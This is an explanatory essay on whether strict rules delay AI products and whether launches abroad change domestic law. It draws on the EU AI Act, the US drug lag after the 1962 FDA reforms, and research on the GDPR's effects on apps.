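# Regulatory arbitrage in AI deployment: whether strict rules delay AI products, and whether products launched abroad change the rules at home

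## What regulatory arbitrage means for AI products, and how to detect it

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging where or how an activity takes place so that lighter rules apply to it. Much of the older writing on the subject concerns tax and banking. In artificial intelligence, it usually concerns deployment, which means making an AI system available to users in a given place. A company with a new chatbot, phone assistant or driverless taxi decides which countries get it first, later or not at all, based partly on differences in law. People disagree about whether those under strict rules get AI later and use it less. They also disagree about how lawmakers in the strict country respond after seeing the product at work abroad, since they may loosen their own rules to get it or tighten them because of what they saw.

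Legal scholars define regulatory arbitrage in several ways, and Pollman (2019) gathers the main definitions in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*. In Victor Fleischer's example, the clearest of those she includes, a company that would be cheaper to govern as a Delaware corporation incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The business is the same in either place, and only its legal treatment differs. Pollman also draws on Annelise Riles to distinguish jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal categories. Uber's classification of its drivers as contractors is categorical. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, foresee another categorical case under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. A company could market a product for schools as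 a "general-purpose AI model" (the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and go into many products) to avoid the heavier duties on high-risk systems, which can include those intended for education.

Decisions about where to launch are jurisdictional, and even there the one name covers four different behaviours.

### Four behaviours under one name

The most literal form of regulatory arbitrage is to move the company. The founders of Kazaa, a file-sharing program of the early 2000s, started it in the Netherlands, faced litigation there, and sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that had no copyright law.

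A company can also launch first where the rules are light, without relocating. A developer that wants to test driverless cars on public roads, for example, will look for a state that allows it. The light rules attract the launch, and the developer may never have considered stricter places.

Withholding a product from a strict market is different, because the company already has customers there and a finished product, but doesn't release it to them. A product that arrives later is a delayed release, and one that never arrives is a non-release. Nobody can tell the two apart on launch day, which makes them hard to count. Whether withholding counts as arbitrage is debatable, since the company gets no lighter treatment in the strict market and gives up revenue there, temporarily or permanently. But people still call it arbitrage because most of the argument about AI in Europe concerns this behaviour.

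The last of the four is choosing the most lenient regulator inside one legal area. In the classic case, from banking, banks have some say over who supervises them. *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage* proposes reversing this by letting bank examiners bid for the banks they supervise and paying them partly for avoiding bank failures. In EU data protection, the authority of the country that hosts a company's main European office leads on cross-border cases. A company that puts that office in Dublin rather than Hamburg therefore also picks a regulator. The text of the law is identical in both cities, but the authorities enforce it differently.

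Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given how many legal differences exist around the world. Part of her answer is that laws come in bundles, so a company cannot combine Vanuatu's copyright law with California's engineers and investors. Public anger at an aggressive scheme can also cost more than the scheme saves. These constraints discourage moving a company much more than changing its launch order, because holding back a feature in 27 countries requires no new office or staff.

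### Market-access rules and location rules

Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. A location rule covers only activity inside a territory, so a company can avoid it by doing that activity elsewhere. Moving doesn't avoid a market-access rule, which covers anyone who sells into the territory, wherever they are based.

The distinction follows *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), which separates elastic targets of regulation from inelastic ones. Capital is elastic because companies will incorporate elsewhere if corporate tax rises far enough. Consumers are inelastic because they mostly stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them has to meet European standards.

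One law can contain both kinds of rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers companies that process data through an establishment in the EU, whoever the data is about, and companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. Pollman recounts that shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Only the first rule would have protected those users, and Facebook avoided it by changing its terms. The same change would not have worked for users in Europe, because the second rule protects them wherever the company is based.

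The AI Act is, for most purposes, a market-access rule. Article 2, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covers providers who place a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers companies outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

That last clause is there because of outsourcing, and the Act's preamble describes the case in *Recital 22*, on the European Commission's AI Act site. Take a firm in Madrid that wants software to rank job applicants. Hiring is one of the sensitive uses that the Act classes as high-risk, so the firm hires a contractor in Singapore, lawfully sends the applications there, and gets back a ranked list. Nobody has sold or run an AI system in the EU. Under Recital 22 the Act should apply to the contractor all the same, to the extent that the output is "intended to be used in the Union", and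 the declared purpose is to prevent circumvention. (There is an exception for foreign public authorities that cooperate with the EU on policing and justice, provided they have adequate safeguards.)

This does not close every gap. Yew and colleagues suggest that a contractor could have a human employee make a decision using an AI system's output, send only that decision to Europe, and argue that no AI output had entered the EU. They also point out that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law applies to training outside the EU, so this obligation may depend on where a model is trained. Both are predictions based on precedents from other fields. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies doing such things in response to the Act.

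If a company can't avoid a strict market-access rule by moving, it can comply or stay out of the market. If it complies, it may find it cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere. Bradford named this the Brussels effect: EU rules spread beyond the EU because firms apply them worldwide (the de facto form) or because other governments copy them (de jure). As an example of the de facto form, Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals rules, wherever it sold the goods. The effect depends on how much it costs to keep two versions. This cost is sometimes low for software, because a company can switch a feature off by country far more easily than it can build a second chemical plant. But Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) point out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that if compliance changes the design early in development, the company must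 maintain two technical stacks in parallel, which makes one global version more attractive.

The opposite worry is a race to the bottom, in which governments take turns weakening their rules to attract business or keep it from leaving. In theory, location rules are the ones at risk, because a business can escape them by moving. Bradford reports that, despite fears, industries have not moved in large numbers to pollution havens or low-tax countries. Whether governments are in such a race over AI is a separate dispute.

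### How governments control AI launches at the end of 2026

Congress has passed no general AI law, and for years the United States was the obvious example of light regulation, but that description is now harder to defend. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a framework under which developers may volunteer unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government has up to 30 days to assess a model, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. It reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress leads with this point in its critique, *The Trump Administration Has Created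 a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls the result de facto licensing, and Axios, in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. States have a patchwork of their own laws, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects to outlast the November midterms. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (known as preemption), as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

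Companies can launch chatbots in the EU without prior approval, but they risk a fine if they breach their legal duties. The AI Act applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Two older laws, the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), matter at least as much to a launch. The DMA makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors.

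Under measures in force since August 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion. The measures cover services to people in mainland China, so they too are market-access rules. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected Chinese rules to spread through global products less easily than European rules do, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market.

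Smaller markets vary a good deal. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in effect since September 2025, contains no fines, bans or mandates, according to AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). The UK kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet companies seem to find it an easier place to launch. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes this to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how data protection law applies to language models. A small country also has less to offer companies in return for compliance, whatever its rules.

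### The launch decision as a calculation

Suppose a company has a finished product and is unsure whether it is legal in a strict market. It can launch now and risk a fine, or wait until the law is clearer. Waiting pays when the expected penalty it avoids exceeds the revenue it loses:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > monthly revenue × months of waiting

In an invented example, a company that launches an AI product now has a 25% chance of a 200 million euro fine, so the expected penalty is 50 million. Legal clarity is six months away. A paid service that would earn 10 million a month loses 60 million by waiting, more than the expected penalty, so the company launches it. A free feature that brings in 2 million a month, perhaps by keeping people loyal to a phone or a social network, loses only 12 million, so the company holds it back. The company makes different decisions even though the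 law, the fine and the legal doubt are the same in both cases. With these figures, it would be worth delaying the paid service for up to five months and the free feature for up to 25.

So a company can honestly regard Europe as too risky for one product and acceptable for another. Some delays also follow from this calculation because the product was not worth much to the company in that market.

The simple version assumes that waiting removes the risk entirely. If the law is just as unclear after six months, the company has lost the revenue and still faces the same 50 million. Waiting is attractive when the law is about to be clarified. A strict but clear rule may cause no waiting, since the company either builds to it or gives up, whereas a vague rule with a large fine can delay products that turn out to have been legal. The simple version also treats the revenue as permanently lost. Some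 customers will subscribe later, which lowers the cost of waiting, and some will have gone to a rival, which raises it.

Company size also matters. The AI Act's fines for the most serious breaches run up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide revenue. For a company with worldwide revenue of 100 billion euros (again an invented figure), the maximum is 7 billion, and even a 1% chance of paying it is an expected cost of 70 million, enough to delay the paid service. The possible fine grows with worldwide revenue, while the revenue at stake comes from only one market, so on this arithmetic the largest companies should be more cautious than mid-sized firms with the same product.

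Legal advice, documentation and testing do not get cheaper with time, and they cost roughly the same whether a country has five million people or three hundred million. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to 400,000 euros for bringing some systems into line with the AI Act. A company would recover that sum in four months in a market that yields a profit of 100,000 euros a month, but it would need almost seventeen years in one that yields 2,000, so it would never launch there. A fixed compliance cost can therefore keep a product out of a small market permanently, even where the rule is reasonable and everyone understands it. A small country can reduce the problem by copying a large neighbour's rules, because the company will already have paid to comply with them.

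Bradford found the same pattern among carmakers. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had almost no influence on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many there, adapted to it.

None of this arithmetic applies where a government must approve the product before launch. The company cannot launch and risk the fine, and the regulator decides how long the company waits.

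### What the evidence has to establish

The popular account of strict AI rules combines three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true: the rules keep AI out, the country falls behind as a result, and it eventually gives in and changes the rules.

- **From rule to late release.** The product has to arrive later because of the rule. A translation that was not ready would produce the same gap in the calendar.
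- **From late release to lower adoption.** Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology, as distinct from whether it is on offer. A product can arrive three months late and make no difference to use a year later, particularly if a rival's equivalent was there throughout. Equally, a country can have every product on day one and use them little.
- **From foreign launch to change in domestic law.** Lawmakers have to change the rule because of what companies launched elsewhere. It is not enough that the launch came first. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, blames late technical standards and an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden for the changes, with no word in that passage about products Europeans were missing. The same preamble justifies the new ban on intimate-image systems by their widespread use,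 so products already in circulation can make the law stricter as well.

The standard tool for the first two links is difference-in-differences, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change where the rule applied with the change where it did not. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that before a new rule, AI features reached the strict market an average of 20 days after their American launch, and reached a comparison country after 10 days. After the rule, the averages are 50 and 15. The delay grew by 30 days in the strict market. It also grew by 5 days in the comparison country without a new rule, perhaps because the products had become harder to run, so the estimate of the rule's effect is 30 − 5 = 25 days. Looking only at the strict market would have given 30 days, and comparing the two markets only after the rule would have given 50 − 15 = 35, because that ignores how much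 slower the strict market already was.

The comparison is valid only if the two places would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two moved together for some time before the rule. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but they don't prove that it held afterward.

The assumption that a rule leaves the comparison country unaffected is less likely to hold for AI than usual. If companies treat Europe as one region and delay British launches along with EU ones, the rules partly affect the UK too, and the estimated effect will be too small. The Brussels effect creates the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule that changed products worldwide would produce no difference between places, however big its effect. Comparing the EU and the UK also reveals little about the text of the GDPR,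 which both have, although it can reveal something about enforcement. Products that never launch have no delay to average, and dropping them from the sample makes a strict market look faster than it is.

Companies know things about their own decisions that no outsider does, but the reasons they give for delays can be biased. Euronews (2026) reported in July that global technology firms increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late or missing products. They may well be right, but a company lobbying against a law has reason to blame it for a delay. Blaming a regulator also sounds better to customers than admitting to a shortage of computing capacity. The bias can run the other way too, when a company in delicate talks with a regulator prefers to cite technical work.

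Working from public sources, GovAI's researchers "tentatively" attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases primarily to regulation. In nine, they thought the main cause was something else, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or a product that was not ready. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in 2026, and GovAI thinks US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

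A company's actions are better evidence than its stated reasons. If a particular law is delaying a product, the product should be missing where that law applies, available in similar countries where it does not, and released fairly soon after the obstacle is removed. The DMA allows a sharper test because it binds only the largest platforms. If the DMA is the cause, smaller rivals with a comparable feature should be launching in Europe on time. If the feature is also missing in Brazil and Japan, translation is a likelier explanation than regulation.

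## New medicines and the drug lag

Medicines are the best-documented case of products arriving late under strict rules. Regulators publish the date on which they approve each drug, so researchers can measure how much later a medicine reaches one country than another, a gap that critics named the drug lag. The United States tightened its drug law in 1962 after news of a disaster abroad, and for about three decades afterwards new drugs tended to reach Britain before the United States. Today companies usually launch new drugs in the United States first.

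### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved it when the American application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Clarke, 2012, *50 Years Ago*). Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and refused to approve the drug. In 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects, and it had harmed thousands of children in Europe.

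Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after filing unless the FDA objected, so thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had let the 60 days pass without objecting. The same law put almost no limits on experimental use. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reportedly pregnant. The law did not require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Seidman counts ten babies with deformities whose mothers took these tablets early in pregnancy. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) gives 17 for the whole country, possibly because that figure includes cases involving tablets from abroad.

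Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but they were about prices and extravagant advertising, and his first bill lacked support. After thalidomide he reintroduced it with safety provisions the FDA had drafted. By then the bill had lost most of its provisions on price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Both houses passed it unanimously in October 1962. Under these Kefauver-Harris amendments, a company had to prove that a drug was safe and, in controlled trials, that it worked, then wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The company also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and get their consent.

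So a product launched abroad changed American law. The evidence for that link is good, because the same senator's bill had stalled before the news arrived. But Wardell and Lasagna (1975), in *Regulation and Drug Development*, argued that the new law's requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who agreed, because laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage and trials at the time were too small. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, objects that a requirement to prove effectiveness was irrelevant, because thalidomide was unsafe, not ineffective.

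These criticisms concern approval, not the rules on trials. Kelsey had already withheld approval of thalidomide under the old law, but the drug still reached pregnant women from American supplies through loosely run experiments. The new rules on test plans and consent addressed that problem.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

Drug companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose compound nobody had marketed before) a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but 16 a year between 1963 and 1970, according to a Stanford University table of figures from the economist Sam Peltzman.

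Peltzman's 1973 study is the best-known attempt to estimate how much of this fall the law caused. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, using measures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was far lower, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

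The loss would matter little if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should drop once they learned it didn't work. He compared demand just after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. By Seidman's account, Peltzman estimated that less spending on ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year, while fewer new drugs and less information about them cost $300 to $400 million and weaker competition cost another $50 million. The magazine Reason, in *Trends* (1973), reported his estimate of the net loss as $250 to $500 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on what Americans spent on drugs.

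That figure left out the rare disasters that the law might prevent and the rare major advances that it might delay. Peltzman treated these separately. He estimated, for example, that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have caused 13,000 additional deaths. He thought such delays would outweigh the disasters averted, but Seidman calls the exercise highly speculative because nobody knows how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect.

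The main weakness of the method is that its forecast is based only on demand. If anything other than the law made drugs harder to discover or companies more cautious after 1962, the model attributes the effect to the law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, and safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that companies would have investigated fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, points out that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had a similar one. Gieringer was himself a critic of FDA approval, so he was not making these points to defend the agency.

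The test for useless drugs also has a problem, because it assumes that doctors find out within four years that a drug doesn't work. Seidman notes that a doctor generally learns little from experience without a large controlled experiment, so steady demand could mean that the drugs worked or that nobody had noticed they didn't. As a second check, Peltzman used expert ratings, which put fewer than 10% of new drugs in the ineffective class both before and after 1962. But he still measured value in money, and Gieringer objects that sales are a poor guide to health because worthless patent medicines had often sold very well.

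### Britain as a comparison

Comparing the United States with Britain controls for some causes that Peltzman's model could not control for, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, which would have affected companies in both countries. Britain responded to thalidomide more mildly than the United States did. From 1963 a committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, under a voluntary arrangement that companies almost always followed, and the law did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

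William Wardell, a pharmacologist, counted 180 new drugs that reached Britain or the United States between 1962 and 1971. Of the 82 that reached both, 43 came to Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 came to the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Of the 98 that had reached only one country by the end of 1971, 77 had reached Britain. The gap was widest in drugs for the heart, lungs and stomach, and there was no clear difference in cancer drugs.

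Wardell's most famous example is nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that is much less dangerous in overdose than barbiturates. Britain had it five years before the FDA approved any drug of its class for sleep. Extrapolating from poisoning records, Wardell and Lasagna estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans during those five years. They judged from how widely New Zealand's doctors had switched to nitrazepam that introducing it earlier, with vigorous promotion and official backing, would have prevented a third of the deaths, or a little over 1,200. Later writers have tended to repeat the larger number. Henninger, for instance, cites the 3,700 without the reduction to a third.

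Even the smaller estimate is uncertain, because part of the loss came from prescribing habits and not from a missing product. American doctors could already prescribe Valium, a related drug, as a sleeping pill, although official policy discouraged it. Counting drugs also doesn't measure their safety. Ibufenac, an arthritis drug sold in Britain, was withdrawn after it damaged patients' livers. Wardell and Lasagna considered such harm small compared with the harm from older drugs, and they concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by waiting. But in 1982 the FDA put the arthritis drug Oraflex through its new fast track, partly on foreign data, and the manufacturer had to withdraw it after it poisoned 61 British and 11 American patients, by Gieringer's count.

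Wardell also asked doctors in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs in use in Britain, and on average they had heard of 1.6. Only six of 45 specialists in the relevant fields knew of salbutamol, which had become the favourite asthma drug of British experts in a parallel survey. People are unlikely to press for looser rules to get a product they have never heard of.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) made a more formal comparison with Britain, in effect an early difference-in-differences study. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the American figure fell roughly sixfold, from 0.232 to 0.039, while the British figure fell roughly threefold, from 0.408 to 0.144. If the American industry would otherwise have declined as much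 as the British one, the American law caused the remaining decline, a factor of about two. Using regressions with varying assumptions, they estimated that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. That was more than a third of the total rise in cost, but most of the rise had other causes.

Grabowski and colleagues knew that Britain was an imperfect control. British companies developed drugs with the American market in mind, so the American law raised their costs too, and Britain had tightened its own rules a little. Both problems make the estimate too low. But the baseline uses only two years of British data, and any other shock that hit only American companies around 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Later data support their reading. Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, and between 1966–70 and 1970–74 British productivity fell by 58% while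 American productivity fell by 26%.

Their study is more about the cost of inventing drugs than the order of launches, but in earlier work Grabowski and Vernon found companies doing what people now call regulatory arbitrage. Before 1962, American companies usually launched their discoveries at home and exported them later. After 1962, a steadily growing share of drugs discovered in the United States went on sale in Britain first, or only there. The change took years, partly because American law made it hard to export a drug that the FDA was still reviewing.

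### How the lag reversed

Foreign medicines, which had helped to tighten American rules in 1962, helped to loosen them in the late 1980s. By then many patients knew that drugs they couldn't get at home were available abroad. Researchers at Tufts University found that 72% of 46 drugs approved in the United States in 1985 and 1986 had been available abroad earlier, by an average of 5.5 years. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters against slow approvals, and Henninger describes patient groups smuggling unapproved drugs in from Mexico. The FDA cleared the AIDS drug AZT in record time.

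In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying fees with their applications, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target times for its decisions. Ceccoli (2002), in *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, cites a consensus among researchers that the American lag lasted until at least the mid-1990s. The lag has since reversed. The FDA took an average of 7 months to approve a new drug before 1962 and 27 months by 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues' admittedly crude figures. The median for drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 was 9.6 months.

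The fees were probably one of several reasons that approvals became faster. In the same year that the fees began, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit. Reforms in the early 1980s had already cut the approval time for important drugs by as much as 40%, to 19 months, according to Gieringer. Economists' estimates of the cost of delay may also have had an influence. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, sees the influence of Peltzman's findings in two later changes, the 2017 renewal of fees for generic drugs and the rapid approval of vaccines in 2020.

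Faster decisions could be worse. Researchers found that approvals bunched in the two months before the FDA's review deadlines, and that drugs approved in those months later had safety problems more often than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. Even if the finding holds, it concerns decisions rushed at the end of a review, and a well-staffed agency could in principle be fast without rushing.

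### When companies apply and how fast regulators decide

A drug's arrival date depends on when the company applies and how long the regulator takes to review the application. Wardell had only launch dates, so he could not separate the two. Papanicolas, Wouters, Sawaya and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Review Times for New Drugs and Submission Delays*. They took all 241 new drugs that the FDA or its EU counterpart, the European Medicines Agency, approved from 2014 to 2018, and tracked their progress at five regulators until the end of 2022. The submission delay is the time between a company's first application to any of the five and its application to the regulator in question.

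| Regulator | Share of the 241 drugs submitted | Median submission delay (months) | Median review time (months) | Median gap after FDA approval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98% | 0 | 9.6 | – |
| European Union | 85% | 0.6 | 14.1 | 5.2 |
| Canada | 71% | 7.9 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Japan | 49% | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Australia | 63% | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

Regulators' review times ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months, while submission delays ranged from 0 to 18.5 months. Japan's regulator was the fastest, but companies had submitted only half the drugs there. Refusals can't explain the missing drugs either, since no regulator reviewed and failed to approve more than 2% of them. Papanicolas and colleagues conclude that availability depended more on when companies applied than on how fast regulators worked.

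The EU fits that conclusion less well, because the regulator's pace still mattered there. Companies applied almost as soon as in the United States, but the European review took 4.5 months longer at the median, which is most of the 5.2-month gap in approvals.

The delays also depended on how useful a drug was. Papanicolas and colleagues classed a drug as having moderate to high value if authorities in Canada, France or Germany had judged it at least a moderate improvement on existing treatment, and 62 of the 241 qualified. Companies submitted these about six months earlier than the others on average, after adjusting for price, market size and type of drug. In Australia the median delay was 8.1 months for the more valuable drugs and 24.3 months for the rest. In Canada it was 5.8 and 14.8 months. "Everybody's getting those important new drugs quickly," Papanicolas said in the Brown University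 School of Public Health article *Timing is everything* (2026). That overstates how quickly Japan gets them. Companies had not submitted 27% of the more valuable drugs there by the end of 2022, and they took nearly ten months to submit the others.

The most likely explanation is commercial. Companies can set their own launch prices in the United States, the largest drug market. In the other countries, public bodies assess how much a new drug adds to existing treatments and negotiate its price accordingly, so companies have less to gain there from a drug that adds little. Larger markets and higher launch prices were each associated with earlier submission. Regulation would still contribute to such a delay, but through price rules rather than safety rules.

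The study lacked submission dates for 47% of the drugs that Australia approved, so the figure of 18.5 months is uncertain. The interval between American and Australian approval, which can be measured without submission dates, was shorter, at 11.9 months. The study also cannot establish what caused the delays. A company may apply late because it expects a regulator to demand more evidence, and the effect of the regulator's strictness is then recorded as the company's delay. Drugs that went to the FDA first show some sign of this. Companies submitted those with accelerated approval to other regulators about seven months later than the rest, and cancer drugs with accelerated approval about fourteen months later.

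### Why a company may want to be late

Some countries set their drug prices based on what other countries pay, a practice called international reference pricing. A low price in one country then costs the drug company money in others.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company sells a million packs of a drug a year in a large country at 100 euros each. A small neighbouring country would buy 50,000 packs a year at 60 euros, for 3 million euros in revenue. If the large country caps its price at the lowest price its neighbours pay, launching in the small country cuts the large country's price to 60 euros and loses the company 40 million euros a year. Even if the large country's price fell by only 4 euros, the company would lose 4 million to gain 3 million. It will therefore stay out until the small country offers nearly as much as the large one, or until sales in the large country no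 longer matter. Patients in the small country wait in the meantime, although their regulator might have approved the drug in a few months.

Papanicolas and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they cite research suggesting that it leads companies to delay applications in countries with lower prices, and they think it could explain some of the pattern they found. The American "most-favoured-nation" policy could make the effect much stronger by linking American drug prices to those in comparable countries. A discount in Canada or Australia could then reduce revenue in the market where companies earn the most, giving them a reason to launch later abroad or insist on higher prices there. This is a prediction, and Papanicolas told Brown University in February 2026 that nobody yet knew whether the policy would change where and when companies apply, or how the American authorities would treat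 drugs not yet on sale elsewhere.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference is that a medicine needs approval before anyone can sell it, while most AI products outside China do not. Although the American review of unreleased models is officially voluntary, its 30-day limit makes it look more like the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA a deadline to object, than the 1962 law.

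A drug has a submission date, so researchers can divide its delay into the company's part and the regulator's part. An AI model that reaches Europe four months late usually has no such date, so outsiders can't make that division. The remedy also differs. User fees helped for drugs because applications were waiting for reviewers. Where AI companies are waiting to learn what the law means, extra reviewers won't help unless they answer that question.

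The drug studies measured delays in years, during which the drug itself stayed the same. An AI company may replace its model several times in three years, so late users may get a newer version. Peltzman's method of multiplying a yearly benefit by the years of delay would therefore give a misleading estimate for AI. Reference pricing has no close equivalent either, because governments don't negotiate the price of a chatbot subscription. A company might still hold back a product for a related reason, fearing that a concession to one regulator would lead others to demand the same.

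Other parts of the comparison between drugs and AI still hold. A product may be late because of the company's choice as much as the regulator's speed, and a company would be expected to delay its most valuable products least. A similar country can serve as a control, with the same weakness that Britain had. But public ignorance of products abroad protects a strict AI law much less than it protected the FDA in the early 1970s, since people can read about a new chatbot on the day it launches anywhere.

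A country that gets a product late can also learn from the countries that had it first. This advantage was unusually clear with thalidomide, because the injuries were visible, severe and specific to one drug. Harm from a chatbot is usually harder to trace to the product, so a strict country may watch others use it for a year and still not know whether it was right to wait.

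## What the GDPR did to apps and investment, and how it spread

Unlike a new medicine, an app needs no approval under data protection law, so a company can launch it in Europe as soon as it is finished. The GDPR changes the cost and risk of running the app there. Economists have therefore mostly measured how much the number of apps, investment in start-ups, and websites' use of outside suppliers fell after the law took effect in May 2018.

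### What the law costs a software company

Many of the GDPR's requirements extend or refine those of a 1995 directive, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains. In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the economic literature, Johnson (2023) writes that enforcement of the older rules was so weak that some companies could ignore them.

The GDPR treats any information relating to a person as personal data, including the identifier in a browser cookie. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, usually the user's consent, the need to fulfil a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that doesn't override the user's privacy. An online shop can use a customer's address for delivery without asking for consent. An advertising company that tracks people across websites generally needs their active consent, which must be as easy to withdraw as to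 give. Some research finds that an advertisement sells for twice as much when it comes with a cross-site identifier, so each refusal costs money. A small Spanish company told Silicon Continent, a blog by a former member of the European Parliament, that its database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 to 15,000 when the law took effect, because it needed explicit consent.

Users can also see, correct and delete their data or take it to a competitor, and the company needs staff and software to handle their requests. It has to audit risky uses of data and report breaches within 72 hours. Much of this work costs about the same for a small company as for a large one.

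The maximum GDPR fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Most of the 1,279 fines public by September 2022 were for 10,000 euros or less, but Meta was fined 1.2 billion euros in May 2023.

A Canadian shop that ships to customers in the EU risks the same fine. For a large company, the maximum fine equals two years of European revenue if it earns 2% of its revenue in the EU, but about 5% of one year's European revenue if it earns 80% there. In line with this, Johnson reports that when researchers scanned websites as a French visitor would see them, foreign sites with few European users had cut their outside suppliers more than sites with a mainly European audience.

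This reach makes the law's effects hard to study. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) sorts visits by whether the website and the user are in the EU, and the law applies to three of the four combinations. Only visits by non-EU users to non-EU websites can serve as a control group, and the Brussels effect may affect even those.

### Did the law remove a third of Android apps?

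The most quoted estimate of the GDPR's effect on apps comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third by the end of 2018. Around 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

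They also found that 47% fewer new apps entered the market after the law. This was harder to measure because they discovered new apps through Google's lists of "similar apps", often months after launch. A simple count would therefore miss many recent apps. One way they corrected for this was to compare only apps found within three months of launch, before and after the law.

Janßen and colleagues asked whether the missing apps would have been any good, as Peltzman had asked about the drugs missing after 1962. After the law, total use of each quarter's new apps fell by 45%, relative to the number of Android users. The number of new apps fell by almost the same proportion, which suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that launched. If developers had been able to tell in advance which apps would flop, they would have dropped those, and total use would barely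 have changed.

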